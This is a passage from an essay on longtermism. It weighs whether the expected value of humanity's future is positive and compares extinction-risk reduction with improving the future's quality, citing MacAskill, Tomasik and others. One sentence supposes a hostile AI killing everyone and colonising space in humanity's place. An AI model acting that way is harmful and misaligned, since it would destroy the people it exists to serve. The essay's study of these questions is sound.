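Most resources fall under b, and people know the least about it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first considered a future that extends the present into space, with humans, farm animals and wild animals all multiplying. Earth has about 10,000 times as many vertebrates as humans, and between 100 million and 10 billion times as many insects and spiders, so the value of such a future depends on how much a small animal's welfare counts.

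Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gives a positive total if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate, but a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominate. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human would count a millionth as much by the first method and a thousandth as much by the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in the model, which also assumes that humanity stays roughly as it is, and they rely more on their argument about what future owners will want.

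Future minds may suffer less than animals do. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Animals try to end pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so they have less time to learn from pain. A single injury can also deprive an animal of all its future offspring, far more than any single meal could add. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who credit these ideas to Carl Shulman, point out that designers of digital minds needn't copy this imbalance.

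They also expect working minds to produce much less feeling per unit of energy than minds built to feel. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and conscious experience uses only part of that. If this is typical, b should be close to zero even if many workers are miserable, because deliberately created bliss would be much more concentrated. But the same reasoning applies to deliberately created misery, which makes s more important.

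Jacy doubts that this is enough reason for optimism. Past moral progress has mostly concerned humans, who could argue and organise, but future minds that can suffer may be small, strange and unable to protect themselves. Owners who cooperate with each other might leave these minds out because they have nothing to offer.

Jacy weighs a unit of suffering the same as a unit of happiness, so this pessimism mainly concerns what owners will do, and therefore b and s. The essay allows that suffering may take fewer resources to produce, which would raise w.

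Factory farming appears on both sides of Jacy's list. Farmers don't want animals to suffer, which suggests that people mean well. But people could end factory farming and choose not to, which suggests that good intentions may not achieve much. The critic adds that a forecaster in 1921 who expected moral progress to outpace any new harm would have been badly wrong, because factory farming had yet to expand.

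Even an unlikely new harm can matter if it is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance that people fill a million planets with wildlife adds as much expected suffering as the certainty of one more Earth.

In Tomasik's estimate, *a* matters only when altruists relieve suffering, and he allows for one large opportunity to do so. He sees perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that ordinary physical processes throughout the universe involve suffering. People might then learn to change those processes, and most would agree to do so if they didn't have to give up much else. He calls the idea very speculative.

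### Preventing extinction or improving what follows

Suppose humanity has a chance P of surviving, and the future has an expected value of F if it does. If extinction has a value of zero, the overall expected value is P × F.

In an example close to his own views, MacAskill sets P at 80% and F at 10%. Eliminating the risk of extinction would add 20% × 10%, or 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72 points, 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. If P were 99% and F were 1%, the factor would be almost 10,000.

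The strongest form of the cheap altruism argument would change this comparison. If owners spent nearly all their resources on altruism and spent them well, F might be 90%. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only 8. Someone who believes that abundance will make nearly everyone generous should therefore worry most about survival. There is much more room to improve the future if altruists control only 1% of resources.

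Room for improvement doesn't show where effort would do the most good. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* compares small changes, which are all that anyone can hope to achieve. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* favours improving the future when

P × (gain in F) > F × (gain in P).

With MacAskill's numbers, an extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of P. Working on survival would still be better if a point of P were more than eight times as easy to gain. MacAskill sees the uncertainty about how easy each is to raise as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

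He gives two further reasons to work on F. Most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, so survival is less neglected than the quality of the distant future. A world narrowly saved from extinction is also more likely to be badly run, so its future may be worth less than average.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing extinction should be a major part of any effort to help the long-term future. They argue that people can identify specific risks this century and have reasonable ideas about how to reduce them. Preventing extinction would also still make a difference millions of years later, while improvements to people's values might fade within a few generations. They accept that this advantage may disappear if values are about to become permanent.

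### If the expected value is negative

All this assumes that F is positive. In the scenarios with w at 10, F was −2.1%, so removing a 20% risk of extinction would lower the expected value by about 0.4 percentage points, while improving the future would still raise it. Jacy argues that F would need to be highly positive for reducing extinction risk to be the top priority, because there are other promising ways to help.

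A negative F is a much weaker reason to welcome extinction than it may appear, because harsher colonisers might take the same galaxies, as in Tomasik's comparison with aliens. If the others arrive with probability p, they have to be more than 1/p times as bad for a pessimist to prefer human survival. (They would have to be even worse if they arrived late and could reach fewer galaxies.)

Optimists should adjust their estimates too. If human colonisation is worth +2.5% and the alternative has a 30% chance of being worth +1%, survival adds 2.2 percentage points rather than 2.5.

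If a hostile AI killed everyone, it would probably colonise space itself. Preventing that outcome changes who owns the galaxies, so we should account for it when estimating a, s and b as well as P.

Efforts to prevent extinction can also prevent lesser disasters. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters does half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. This work also tends to encourage international cooperation, which even someone who cares only about suffering would probably welcome. The critic agrees about cooperation but suggests that people who want more of it should promote it directly.

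Survival is also harder to justify by its *option value*, the benefit of leaving a decision to wiser people. If humanity survives, its descendants could learn that colonising space would be terrible and stay at home. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example with four equally likely cases:

| Correct moral view | Indifferent owners | Good owners |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned with suffering | −100 | −10 |
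| Also values happiness | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If the good owners discover that suffering should be their main concern, they can stay at home and turn the −10 into 0, which raises the average to −1.25. But the indifferent owners won't stay at home to avoid the −100, which is the larger loss.

Jacy makes a related objection. If the worry is that future people will choose badly, assuming that they will use their options well begs the question. They may also be unable to stop once they have sent out self-replicating probes.

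The sum leaves out two other reasons to prevent extinction, neither of which depends on F. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts the 7.6 billion people then alive, whose early deaths would be a terrible harm even if, as the paper says might be true, creating happy people has little or no value. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes philosophers who think humanity's existence is valuable in itself, apart from the welfare of future people.

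A strong fear of bad futures does not justify hastening extinction either. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even people who are right to be very averse to risk might do better to reduce future dangers directly. Tomasik advises bargaining with supporters of space colonisation, and says that fighting them would turn people against those who want to reduce suffering.

### Which term to improve

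Some of the work that MacAskill and Jacy recommend could affect particular terms in the sum. MacAskill wants to stop a small group from seizing power, which would make a cruel sole owner less likely. He also wants rules for settling space and protecting digital beings, while Jacy wants people to extend their moral concern to more kinds of mind. Such rules and wider moral concern could both make b less negative, and wider concern could also raise a.

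In the single future where b was −2%, either doubling the altruistic share to 2% or halving the harm from everything else would bring the total from −0.99% to about zero. Doubling the altruistic share would mean devoting another 200 million galaxies to strangers. Halving the harm might take far fewer resources if the suffering comes from software that could be replaced with painless programs that run almost as fast, but the owners would have to find out that their programs suffer and care enough to replace them.
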